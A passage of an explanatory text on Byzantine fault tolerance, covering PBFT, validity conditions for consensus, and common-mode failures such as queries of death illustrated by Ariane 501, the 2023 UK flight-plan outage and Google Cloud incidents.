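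The commit phase keeps an executed request from losing its number when the leader changes. The prepare phase ensures only that two different requests cannot both be prepared as number 7 in the same view, since their quorums would share a correct replica. Suppose messages get lost and replica 2 is the only correct replica that has prepared the request. If it executed the request immediately and replica 1 then took over as leader, replica 1 might receive reports only from replicas 0 and 3, find no record of the request, and give number 7 to another one. The commit phase makes replica 2 wait until three replicas have prepared the request. At least two of those are correct, and any three replicas that report to a new leader must include one of them.

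When nothing goes wrong, the three phases take 24 messages among four replicas: 3 to pre-prepare, 9 to prepare and 12 to commit. For n replicas the total is 2n(n − 1), so 37 replicas, enough to tolerate 12 faults, would exchange 2,664 messages per request. PBFT can reduce the number of messages per request by ordering many requests as one batch.

### When the leader sends two different orders

Suppose replica 0, the leader, is faulty, and A and B are two genuine client requests. The leader announces A as number 7 to replica 1, announces B as number 7 to replica 2, and sends nothing to replica 3. Each request has the support of the leader and one backup, which is one short of a quorum. No correct replica prepares either request, so the service stalls but does not produce an incorrect result.

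The leader could instead announce A to replica 1 and B to replicas 2 and 3. Replicas 2 and 3 prepare B, but they need a third commit message, which only replica 0 can supply. If it does, they execute B and the client receives two matching replies. Replica 1 falls behind, but it can catch up later by copying a saved state that enough other replicas confirm. If replica 0 withholds its commit message, the service stalls again. A cannot also become number 7 in either case.

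Timers end the stall. A client that gets no answer sends its request to every replica. A backup that waits too long for a request to go through stops taking part in the current view and calls for a new one by sending the other replicas a message with evidence of the requests it has prepared. Replica 1, which is next in the rotation, announces the new view once it has these messages from three replicas, including itself, and attaches them to the announcement. If they show that some replica prepared a request, replica 1 must propose that request again under the same number. It fills any gaps in the numbering with requests that do nothing. The backups work out from the attached messages what replica 1 should have proposed, and reject the announcement if it got this wrong.

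In the example where replicas 2 and 3 prepared B, at least one of them is among the three that report, so B remains number 7. In the earlier example, no correct replica prepared anything, so the new leader can order the two requests either way.

A faulty backup cannot force a change of leader by itself, because at least f + 1 replicas must request one. Faulty replicas can hold the leadership for at most f views in a row. The timeout doubles after each failed attempt, so replicas on a slow network eventually have enough time to finish.

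PBFT replaces leaders but never expels replicas. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, removed replicas that seemed to have failed, and Castro and Liskov describe how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker takes over one replica, keeps it behaving normally, and slows down the healthy ones until the group expels them. The attacker's replica then makes up too large a share of the remaining group.

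### The measured overhead

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT on a replicated version of NFS, a widely used network file system, with four replicas on ordinary workstations. An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 on an unreplicated server. A benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files took 64.48 seconds, 26% longer than on the same file system without replication and 3% longer than on the commercial NFS that came with the workstations.

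The abstract gives the 3% figure, but the 26% is a better measure of how much replication slows the service. The commercial system was slowed by having to write some changes to disk before it replied, while the replicated one kept them safe in the memory of several machines, which was quicker. Both figures are for fault-free operation, as the tested library could not yet replace a leader. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a later version that added a way to restore compromised replicas. With four and seven replicas, it ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than commercial NFS.

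Castro and Liskov estimate that PBFT was more than ten times as fast as Rampart, an earlier system, and attribute much of the improvement to faster cryptography. On a 200 MHz processor, a digital signature took 43 milliseconds to produce. A message authentication code, a short tag computed with a key that two machines share, took about a hundredth of a millisecond. A third machine cannot use such a tag to confirm who sent a message, so the 1999 version still used signatures when it changed leaders.

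### Fewer copies of the service

Using four machines to tolerate one fault is expensive, particularly if each must store all the data and run a separately written version of the program. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) observed that only the ordering of requests needs 3f + 1 replicas. Their ordering replicas give each request a number, with a certificate that any machine can check. A second group executes the requests in that order. Since the order is already settled, this group needs only a correct majority, so 2f + 1 replicas are enough. The client again waits for f + 1 matching replies.

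For one fault, this means four ordering replicas and three copies of the service. The two groups can run on the same machines. Much of the saving is in software, because all services can share the ordering code, but each needs its own execution code. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that normally runs only f + 1 execution replicas and starts more when something fails.

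The separation also helps protect confidential data, which replication makes easier to steal because every extra copy gives an attacker another target. Yin and colleagues put a layer of filtering machines between the two groups so that a compromised execution replica cannot send an incorrect reply containing secrets directly to a client. With this filter, their prototype was 16% slower than BASE, an earlier replicated system, on a file-system benchmark.

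Trusted hardware can also reduce the number of ordering replicas. Each machine contains a small protected component with its own signing key and a counter. The component attaches the next counter value to every message it signs and never uses a value twice, and the other replicas process each machine's messages in counter order. A faulty replica can still lie or stay silent, but it cannot send conflicting messages to different replicas under the same counter value. If it skips a value, the recipients wait for the missing message.

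If replicas cannot equivocate, any two quorums need to share only one member, which may be faulty. The condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1, and with q = n − f this gives n ≥ 2f + 1, the same bound as for crashes. Three replicas can then tolerate one Byzantine fault. This relies on a new assumption, that an attacker who controls a machine cannot break into its protected component. If the attacker does break into the component on even one of the three machines, they can equivocate again, and the two healthy replicas may execute different requests. Since all three machines may contain the same model of component, one design flaw could expose them all.

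### Where these protocols run now

PBFT's descendants run mainly in blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by organisations or individuals that do not trust one another. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary on the 1999 paper, calls PBFT the grandfather of most later protocols of this kind. Tendermint drew on PBFT, and *Fast Tendermint* (2026) describes it as among the most widely deployed of these protocols. Tendermint changes its leader every round, whereas PBFT does so only when the leader seems to have failed. Tendermint works as long as fewer than a third of its replicas are faulty, and it needs three communication steps to decide, the minimum for that level of tolerance.

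Several recent designs give up some fault tolerance to save a round of voting. The leader proposes, the replicas vote once, and a request is final when n − f of them have voted for it. Without a second round, a new leader has to work out from these votes alone whether a request might already be final. It hears from n − f replicas, of which up to f may be faulty and lie about their votes, and another f may be correct but have voted for something else. That leaves at least n − 3f truthful reports in favour of the final request and at most 2f reports against it. The reports in favour are certain to outnumber those against only if n is at least 5f + 1.

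With 100 replicas, a two-step protocol that requires 5f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faults can handle 19 faults, while a three-step protocol can handle 33. *Odontoceti* (2025), which presents one such two-step design, cites 5f + 1 as the proven minimum for two rounds. *Fast Tendermint*, however, points to algorithms that need only 5f − 1 when the leader is honest and the network is timely, and suggests that their complexity has discouraged their use. It adapts Tendermint to the 5f + 1 setting instead of designing a new protocol.

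According to *SNARE* (2026), protocols such as Alpenglow and Kudzu finish quickly when up to about 20% of replicas are Byzantine and fall back to a slower path when more are faulty.

The gains in speed can be modest once a protocol already takes only two steps. Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady (2025), in *Minimmit*, let replicas move on to the next leader with fewer votes than they need to make a transaction final. In their simulation of 50 machines across ten regions, this took 23.1% less time per view and 10.7% less time to complete a transaction than the best earlier two-step protocol. With 50 machines, the 5f + 1 rule allows for 9 faulty ones, while Tendermint would allow for 16.

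## Agreement and validity: consistent outputs need not be correct

The protocols described so far make the correct replicas agree on a value or an order of requests. Agreement alone is easy, because every replica could ignore its input and always answer 0. A useful protocol must therefore also meet a validity condition, which ties the decision to the correct replicas' inputs or to an outside test.

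A decision can satisfy both agreement and validity and still be false. Suppose four replicas, each with its own thermometer, have to agree on the temperature of a room. If they all record 90 °C when no working thermometer showed more than 22 °C, they agree, but the decision is not valid. If the working thermometers show 22 °C and all the replicas record that, the decision is valid, but it is still wrong if most of the room is at 30 °C. In this theory, a "correct" replica follows the protocol and reports its input faithfully, whether or not the input is true.

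### The bad plan in the 1982 paper

Lamport and colleagues started from two requirements. All loyal generals must decide on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. They did not formalise the second requirement, because that would have meant defining a bad plan. Instead, they had each general send his opinion to all the others, and everyone applied the same robust rule, such as a majority vote, to the opinions. A few traitors can then change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and they argue that neither choice could be called bad in that case.

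Majority voting protects the loyal generals from a bad plan if "bad" means that most of them oppose it, but not if it means that the plan would lose the battle. They can be evenly divided between a plan that would succeed and one that would get them all killed, and a single traitor can then tip the vote towards the second.

In the paper's section on real computers, Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the Byzantine Generals Problem guarantees only that all the processors use the same value. For important inputs, they recommend using several devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. If a working device's value changes while the processors are reading it, algorithms that take medians instead of majorities give the processors a value within the range that the device supplied.

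### What a validity condition can require

Suppose that three correct replicas read 20, 21 and 22 °C, and a faulty fourth replica reports 90. The main validity conditions differ in what they allow the replicas to decide:

| Condition | Requirement | Permitted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If all replicas are correct and propose v, decide v | Anything |
| Unanimity | If all correct replicas propose v, decide v | Anything |
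| Strong validity | Decide a value that some correct replica proposed | 20, 21 or 22 |
| Range (or convex) validity | Decide a value between the lowest and highest correct proposals | Anything from 20 to 22 |
| Median validity | Decide a value close to the median of the correct proposals | Values close to 21 |
| Interval validity | Decide a value close to the k-th lowest correct proposal | For k = 1, values close to 20 |
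| External validity | Decide a value that passes a public test | Whatever passes the test |

The names vary between papers. For example, *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) uses "Strong Validity" for what the table calls unanimity.

The classical validity condition, unanimity, requires the correct replicas to decide on a value if they all propose it. When there are only two possible values, this ensures that the decision is always some correct replica's proposal, because if the correct replicas are split, each value has been proposed by at least one of them. With more values, unanimity no longer guarantees this. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, give the example of measuring room temperature. Small measurement errors are inevitable, so the correct participants rarely hold exactly the same number,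 and unanimity then allows them to decide on a temperature that a corrupted participant proposed. Replicated services have a similar problem because correct replicas almost never see exactly the same client requests in exactly the same order (Decentralized Thoughts, 2022).

### Neiger's bound for strong validity

Strong validity would rule out the reading of 90, but it can require many more replicas. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number depends on how many values are possible. In a synchronous network without signatures, n must exceed both 3f and |V| · f, where |V| is the number of possible values.

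Suppose four replicas, one of which may be faulty, must choose between north, east, south and west. Four replicas are enough for ordinary consensus, which requires more than 3f, but guaranteeing that a correct replica proposed the chosen value requires more than |V| · f, which is 4 here. If all four replicas are correct and each proposes a different direction, they still have to decide on one, say north, which only replica 1 proposed. If replica 1 is instead faulty but behaves exactly like a correct replica proposing north, the other three see the same messages and again decide on north, although no correct replica proposed it.

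Signatures cannot expose a replica that misreports only its own input, and randomisation doesn't help either. According to Decentralized Thoughts, when all the replicas are correct, at least one of the four directions must be chosen with a probability of at least a quarter, but the replica that proposed it may instead be faulty.

A fifth replica solves the problem. The replicas share their proposals so that all correct replicas hold the same list, then choose the most common entry, with a fixed rule for ties. Five proposals spread over four directions must include at least two that match. Only one replica is faulty, so at least one of the matching proposals came from a correct replica. If the faulty replica proposes nothing, the list may contain four different directions, but they all come from correct replicas, so any of them is acceptable.

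On an asynchronous network, n must be greater than (|V| + 1) · f, as Fitzi and Garay (2002) proved in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*. The replicas cannot wait for the slowest f proposals, so five replicas would have to act on four proposals, which might all differ. The example with four directions therefore needs six replicas.

The bound makes strong validity impractical for most measurements. A thermometer that reports whole degrees from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so tolerating one fault takes 102 replicas. For an arbitrary 32-bit number, it would take more than four billion.

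Decentralized Thoughts describes a weaker condition that avoids this drawback. If all correct replicas propose the same value, the replicas must still decide on it. Otherwise, they may decide on either a value that a correct replica proposed or a special symbol that means "no value". They can do this by accepting only values that at least f + 1 replicas sent. With readings of 20, 21, 22 and 90, no two replicas sent the same value, so they would decide on the "no value" symbol.

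### Combining sensor readings

A numerical decision can be useful without matching any replica's reading, provided that it lies within the range of the correct readings. The mean can fall outside that range. If three correct replicas report temperatures of 20, 21 and 22 degrees and a faulty one reports 90, the mean is 38.25, and the faulty replica can raise it without limit by reporting a larger number.

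Discarding the highest and lowest readings leaves 21 and 22. The replicas can use either reading, or their average of 21.5, as long as they all follow the same rule. With f possible faults, they discard the f highest and the f lowest readings. If a faulty reading survives, at most f − 1 of the discarded readings are faulty, so at least one of the discarded high readings and one of the discarded low readings are correct. Every surviving reading therefore lies within the correct range. A faulty reading of 21.4 would survive but do no harm. Range validity avoids Neiger's bound because it permits a value within the correct range even if no correct replica proposed it.

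The faulty replica can still influence the average. If it reports 20 or less, the two remaining readings average 20.5, and if it reports 22 or more, they average 21.5. The replicas must also run an agreement algorithm such as OM(1) before discarding any readings, so that they all hold the same list.

Correct nodes cannot calculate the exact median of the correct readings because they cannot identify the faulty reading. Suppose the readings are 20, 21, 22 and 90, and one is faulty. The median of the correct readings is 21 if 90 is faulty, but 22 if 20 is faulty. Median validity therefore requires only a value close to the correct median, and interval validity is similarly approximate.

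Range validity is also useless if the numbers are only labels. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of an election with numbered candidates, where votes for candidates 1 and 3 are no reason to elect candidate 2.

Positions and other vectors need more replicas. Suppose three correct receivers report points along a straight road, (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), and a faulty one reports (0, 0). If the replicas discard the highest and lowest value of each coordinate separately, 0 and 5 remain for each. Averaging them gives (2.5, 2.5), which is well off the road.

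For vectors, the equivalent of the range is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the correct points. For three points in a plane, this is normally a triangle. Suppose only three replicas report, their points form a triangle, and any one of them may be faulty. The decision must lie on the side between the two correct points. Because the faulty replica is unknown, the decision would have to lie on all three sides, and no point does. Three replicas are therefore too few in a plane, even with signatures. Four replicas at the corners of a triangular pyramid are too few in three dimensions for the same reason, since no point lies on all four faces. By this argument, tolerating one fault in d dimensions takes at least d + 2 replicas, so a vector of 100 measurements would take at least 102. Asynchrony increases the number further. In a plane, Constantinescu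 and colleagues give the requirement as n > 3f on a synchronous network and n > 4f on an asynchronous one.

### Testing the value itself

Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, introduced external validity as a different solution. They objected that earlier protocols for choosing among many values could fall back on a default when the honest parties disagreed, and so decide on a value no honest party had proposed. In their definition, the application supplies a test that every party knows and can compute efficiently, and honest parties decide only on values that pass.

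In a replicated service, external validity typically requires that the client signed the request. This prevents a faulty leader from inventing a request, though the leader can still favour one genuine request over another. Decentralized Thoughts describes external validity as the standard for blockchain protocols that use signatures.

A faulty replica's proposal can win if it passes the test, so the protection depends on how well the test detects wrong answers. For some problems, the test can establish that the answer is right. If the replicas have to find two factors of a large number, each can multiply the proposed factors and check the result. A temperature reading can't be checked this way. A test that accepts anything from −40 to 60 °C would reject a reading of 90 °C but accept a faulty reading of 55 °C. Similarly, a valid signature shows that somebody used the client's key, but the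 request may be a mistake, or someone may have stolen the key.

### Votes and narrow majorities

Strong validity is too weak for a vote, because it allows the replicas to decide on a value that only one correct replica proposed, even if all the other correct replicas proposed something else. Ideally, they would decide on the most common value among the correct replicas. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) defines a looser requirement, that no other value was proposed by over δ more correct replicas than the chosen one.

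On an asynchronous network, the value most correct replicas vote for is guaranteed to win only if it leads by some margin. Suppose nine replicas, one of them faulty, vote on which of two clients sent its request first. Five correct replicas vote for client A and three for client B. The faulty replica votes for B, and one of the votes for A is slow to arrive. The replicas cannot wait for it, so they count four votes for each client and may decide on B. Decentralized Thoughts explains that a lead of 2f correct votes is not enough to guarantee victory, however many replicas there are, but a lead of 2f + 1 is.

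With four replicas and one fault, only three replicas are correct, so a lead of three votes means that they all agree. A service on four replicas can therefore guarantee that all correct replicas process requests in the same order, but not that most of them received the requests in that order. A faulty replica can also lie about which request arrived first with little risk of detection, because the others have no record of when requests reached it.

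### Which conditions are achievable

Civit and colleagues determined which validity conditions are achievable on a partially synchronous network. They define a condition as a rule that maps the identities and proposals of the correct replicas to a set of permitted decisions. A condition is trivial if some value is always permitted. If the replicas know such a value, they can decide on it without exchanging messages.

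When n is 3f or less, only trivial validity conditions are achievable, so a designer with too few replicas cannot solve the problem by choosing a weaker nontrivial condition. Even weak validity, which requires nothing unless every replica is correct, needs at least 3f + 1 replicas.

With at least 3f + 1 replicas, a validity condition is achievable if and only if it meets what Civit and colleagues call the similarity condition. Two situations are similar if they share at least one correct replica and every correct replica they share makes the same proposal in both. A replica that has received n − f proposals cannot determine which of many similar situations it is in, because the silent replicas may be correct and some of the senders may be faulty. The replicas must therefore be able to compute a decision that the validity condition permits in every situation similar to the one they observe.

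Strong validity requires the replicas to decide on a value that a correct replica proposed. This cannot be guaranteed with four replicas, one possible fault and three possible values if a slow replica is indistinguishable from a faulty one. Suppose that replicas 1, 2 and 3 propose red, green and blue, and replica 4 is silent. Red is unsafe because replica 1 may be faulty and replica 4 may be correct but slow, with green as its proposal. The same reasoning rules out green and blue. With only two possible values, at least two of the three proposals must match, and at least one of those comes from a correct replica, so the matching value is safe.

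Civit and colleagues also give an algorithm, Universal, that can meet any achievable validity condition. The replicas agree on a list of n − f proposals and then all apply the same function to it. This is close to the 1982 approach of sharing every opinion and then voting, except that the list leaves out f replicas that may be slow. With signatures, Universal uses on the order of n² messages. Every non-trivial condition can require more than (f/2)² messages, so a weaker condition does not save much communication when f is a fixed share of n. These results do not cover external validity.

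Constantinescu and colleagues extended the analysis to protocols that must work on both synchronous and asynchronous networks without knowing which they are on. If a protocol with n replicas must tolerate s faults in the first case and a in the second, every non-trivial validity condition requires n > 2s + a, even with signatures. On a synchronous network, Dolev and Strong's signed broadcast can achieve weak validity with any number of faults below n. If the protocol must also work on an asynchronous network, even one with no faulty replicas, it can tolerate faults in only fewer than half of the replicas on the synchronous one.

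### When every correct replica is wrong

Suppose most of the room is at 30 °C, but three correct replicas read 21 because their thermometers are mounted next to an air conditioner. The thermometers work, and the replicas report their readings faithfully. The fourth replica is faulty and happens to report 30. Unanimity and strong validity require the replicas to decide on 21, and so does range validity, since the highest and lowest correct readings are both 21. Discarding the highest and lowest readings removes the only one that matches most of the room, and a test for plausible temperatures accepts 21.

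A cleverer way of combining the four numbers would not help. If the room were at 21 °C and the fourth thermometer were broken, the replicas would receive exactly the same readings, and 21 would be the right answer. A protocol that has only these readings cannot distinguish the two cases.

Adding replicas does not correct an error that all of them share. If every replica's thermometer hangs by the air conditioner, the replicas will agree on a temperature that is too low for the room. Correcting this would require enough replicas with thermometers elsewhere in the room to outvote those by the air conditioner. The same problem arises with programs that share a bug or AI models that share an error.

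## Requests that bring down every replica

Replicas that share a bug can agree on a wrong answer, and a single request can also make them all fail. Engineers call such a request a query of death, or a poison pill. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a handbook chapter on running large services, defines it as a request whose contents trigger a failure in the process that handles it. Even a well-formed request from an honest client can do this if it reaches a bug in the program.

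Overload can also take down a whole service, but in a different way. In Google's example, two clusters of servers share the traffic and one fails. The other was handling 1,000 requests per second and now receives 1,200, which is more than it can handle. Its servers begin to crash, and each crash adds to the load on the rest. Spare capacity helps prevent this, and cutting the traffic far enough ends it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests per second may have to drop to about 1,000 before it can recover. Neither measure works against a query of death, because it crashes servers regardless of their load.

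Byzantine fault tolerance handles a replica that fails by itself, because of a damaged chip or an intruder, by having the other replicas outvote it. A query of death instead causes a common-mode failure, in which several replicas fail from the same cause.

### None or all

In state machine replication, the correct replicas usually run the same deterministic program and are in the same state, so a request that crashes one of them crashes them all. The failures then exceed the limited fraction that the threshold model allows for.

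The agreement protocol itself delivers the lethal request to every replica. Suppose that request 7 in PBFT is a query of death. The replicas can order it safely because ordering does not involve running it. By the time the first replica executes it and crashes, the commit phase has ensured that no change of leader can remove it from position 7. The other replicas then execute it and crash too. Restarting does not help, because a replica that returns to its last saved state has to process request 7 before request 8. More than f replicas have failed, so the protocol's guarantees no longer apply, even though nobody has broken into any machine and the protocol has worked as designed. In Yin and colleagues' design, the separate ordering replicas would survive, but the replicas that run the service would still crash.

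A request that crashes one replica may not crash another, because some bugs depend on how much memory is free or how a machine schedules its tasks. Replicas that run different programs may not share the bug at all, which is the reason for design diversity.

Many services use no agreement protocol and send each request to a single server. A query of death can still crash one server after another if the client or the load balancer responds to each crash by trying another server. Google advises clients never to retry malformed requests, because they cannot succeed, but a client often cannot tell whether its request caused the crash.

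A request that makes every replica return the same wrong answer is harder to notice than one that crashes them all, because the client receives matching replies.

### How far more replicas help

Extra replicas help only against independent failures. But the Amazon Web Services article *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* points out that in most distributed systems, every server runs exactly the same software.

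Suppose that each replica has a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary request, independently of the others, and that 0.1% of all requests bring down every replica. A single replica then fails on about 1.1% of requests (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01). Three replicas under a majority vote fail on an ordinary request only if at least two of them fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Including the requests that bring down every replica raises the total failure rate to about 0.13%.

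| Replicas | Failure rate with no lethal requests | Failure rate with 0.1% lethal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Going from three replicas to seven reduces independent failures by a factor of almost 900, but the total failure rate falls only from 0.13% to 0.10%. No number of replicas brings that rate below 0.1%. Halving the share of requests that bring down every replica, while keeping three replicas, would reduce it to 0.08%, so past a certain point fixing bugs helps more than adding machines.

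This calculation counts a request that brings down every replica as a single failure, which is optimistic. If the service loses the next 100 requests while the replicas restart, the failure rate rises to about 9%.

The 0.1% floor also depends on lethal requests arriving by chance. An attacker who knows one can keep sending it, and the service will fail every time, however many replicas it has. The defence depends on how hard it is to find a lethal request, and adding identical replicas does not make that harder.

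### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, to measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran in parallel so that the on-board computer could switch to it immediately. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, both stopped at almost the same time. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

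*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to an error that occurred when software converted a number called the horizontal bias to a format too small to hold it. Engineers had identified seven variables that carried this risk but protected only four, to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the board found no evidence that anybody had used flight-path data to check the unprotected variables.

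The specification told each unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This is reasonable if a broken part caused the error, because the other unit can take over. But on this flight the standby unit stopped first, so the computer had nothing to switch to when the active one failed. The board described the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment" and blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The input that triggered the error was the rocket's own motion, which both units were measuring. The alignment software that contained the faulty calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

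### One flight plan in 15 million

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with international standards. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, explains the failure at NATS, which runs the country's en-route air traffic control.

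The program had to identify where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It rejected the first two candidate exit points because a European system had added them and they were not in the airline's filed plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. That code appeared in the filed plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the program found an exit point that came long before the entry point. It treated the data as corrupt and went into maintenance mode to keep false data from reaching controllers.

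The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. Both systems were out within about 20 seconds. NATS (2023) reported that the system had previously processed more than 15 million plans. Its design document had covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code.

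Requests that bring down every replica were far rarer here than in the worked example, but this one did much more damage than a single failed request. The system that forwarded the plans kept each one in a queue until the program confirmed that the plan had been processed, so it sent the same plan again whenever engineers restored the connection. According to NATS, the failure began at 08:32, engineers contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, and by 12:58 they were isolating the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a busy hour of automatic processing. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others.

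### Google Cloud and two cases from 2026

A query of death can also be a stored record that every replica reads. On 12 June 2025, such a record caused an outage across Google Cloud. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's Service Control program checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to the program, region by region. The gradual rollout did not reveal a bug in the new code because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

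Two weeks later, somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Because of this overload, one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

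Google Cloud (2026) has since reported two comparable incidents. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change made a safety filter malfunction on certain requests, and the service that ran the filter lost capacity. All of Google's Gemini AI models on its Vertex platform relied on that filter, so having several models gave no protection, and customers had trouble with every one of them for almost two hours.

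In the other incident, on 20 October 2026, two controllers failed to start the generators at a UK data centre, although neither had crashed. The data centre had two electricity feeds, A and B. Technicians had disconnected feed B for repairs when an underground cable fault cut feed A. The controllers, one active and one standby, ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which sat on the live side of feed B's open switch. Both registered a healthy supply, so a vote between them would not have caught the error. The batteries ran out, and customers had problems for about six hours.

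### Canary requests and quarantine

Google's search system used to face queries of death on a large scale, because it sent each query to thousands of machines in parallel. High Scalability's *Strategy* summarises a lecture by the Google engineer Jeff Dean on how the company dealt with them. Google replayed a month of old queries against new software to see whether any of them crashed it. This could not catch queries that nobody had sent before, so the system also used canary requests:

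1. It sends the query to one machine.
2. If that machine answers, it sends the query to all the others.
3. If the machine crashes, it tries the query on another machine, in case the first crash was a coincidence.
4. After a certain number of crashes, it rejects the query and logs it for debugging.

A query of death then crashes a few machines instead of thousands. But the test delays every query, because the rest of the work can't begin until the canary responds. It also detects only failures that show up immediately. A request that produces a wrong answer, or that damages the machine's memory and causes a crash an hour later, will pass.

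Canary requests are harder to use in a replicated service that stores data. The replica that tries a request first would change its state before the others had agreed to process the request, so it would need a way to undo the change. A faulty replica could also falsely claim that a harmless request had crashed it, so the others need f + 1 crash reports to be sure that at least one is true. With four replicas and one possible fault, confirming one lethal request may crash two healthy replicas, which leaves too few for a quorum until one restarts. Separate test machines avoid the problem but cost money.

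Quarantine means setting aside a request that has repeatedly crashed a server, so the server can move on to the next one. The UK system had no such mechanism. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the CAA's review panel that the system must not lose any message, because later messages may amend earlier ones and an amendment may be corrupted if the original is missing. The company conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

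Replicas must also agree on whether to skip a request. If one replica skips request 7 and another executes it, their states diverge. The simplest solution is for the program to catch the error, undo any partial changes and return an error message. Since all the correct replicas run the same program, they all do this at the same point. This approach works only for errors that the program can detect, and programmers have to write the recovery code without knowing which bug it will have to handle.

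### Staged rollout and shuffle sharding

Operators can limit the damage from a new bug by deploying each change to a few servers first. AWS divides its infrastructure into zones with separate power and networks, and its patching system updates servers in only one zone at a time. If a new version crashes on ordinary traffic, most servers are still running the old one.

This does not help against a bug that has already spread everywhere. The flight-plan program had been in use for almost five years when it failed. The Google Cloud outage exposed another gap, because Google had introduced the code in stages but not the data that triggered the bug. Google has promised to copy such data gradually in future and to put new code behind switches that it can turn on region by region. New quotas and urgent security fixes then take longer to apply everywhere. Replicas that vote on results must also give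 the same answers during the transition, when some run the old version and others the new one.

Shuffle sharding limits how many servers any one customer can reach. Bray (2019), in *On Sharding*, says that poison pills are "not rare at all" and that shuffle sharding is usually the smartest defence. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) illustrates it with eight cells, or identical, independent copies of a service. Ordinary sharding could divide them into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers. If one customer sends a query of death, it takes down that customer's pair, and everyone in that quarter loses the service.

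With shuffle sharding, each customer gets one of the 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If a customer brings down both cells in its pair, the other customers fare as follows:

- Those with the same pair, 1 of the 28, lose the service.
- Those with one cell in common, 12 of the 28, can continue on their other cell, provided that their software tries it.
- Those with neither cell, 15 of the 28, notice nothing, unless the extra traffic slows their cells down.

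If customers are spread evenly over the pairs, the failure of the same two cells leaves about 3.6% of them without service instead of 25%. The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. Amazon's Route 53, which translates internet names into addresses, spreads its customers' domains over 2,048 virtual servers, according to the software blog brandur. If each domain uses four of them, about 730 billion combinations are possible.

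The customer who sent the lethal request still loses every server assigned to them. An attacker with several accounts can reach more servers. Four accounts could be enough to reach eight cells, while reaching 2,048 servers in groups of four would take at least 512 accounts.

Shuffle sharding works because no request reaches every server, so it cannot protect replicas that all have to process the same requests. An operator could instead give each customer a separate group of replicas, but the service would then have no single order for all its requests. That is acceptable for internet addresses, which customers manage independently, but it is a problem for a ledger on which any customer may pay any other.

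### Stopping or continuing to serve

When a program meets an input that it cannot handle, it can stop or continue with whatever it has. NATS argues that its system was right to stop because passing the flight plan on would have risked giving controllers false information. NATS says the program also could not skip the plan and continue, because it could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan or affected many. Stopping set off an alarm and brought in the engineers. The failure caused no reported safety incidents, and about three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated.

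The CAA's panel discussed this with NATS at length and still concluded that the system should have had better protection, such as quarantine. The panel has the stronger case, because after millions of successful plans, a single odd one was a more likely explanation than general corruption. The program could have set aside that plan and any later amendments to it, alerted the staff, and stopped only if other plans also began to fail. This would have kept false data from controllers and addressed NATS's worry that many plans might be affected.

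Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe state. Aircraft can wait on the ground, but a rocket in flight needs guidance. The Ariane board therefore recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. Those data may be wrong, but the two units on Ariane 501 gave the computer no usable attitude data.

Google has promised that Service Control will "fail open", meaning that if one of its checks breaks down, it will let requests through without that check. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for a while. It would be dangerous for a check on who may read a file, and a safety filter that failed open would let through the material it was meant to block.

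An attacker who knows a query of death can exploit either policy, because one message shuts down a system that stops on failure or switches off the check in a system that fails open. The attacker gains less from quarantine, provided that the program recognises the failure and can confine it to the request that caused it.

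## Independent failures and diversity among replicas

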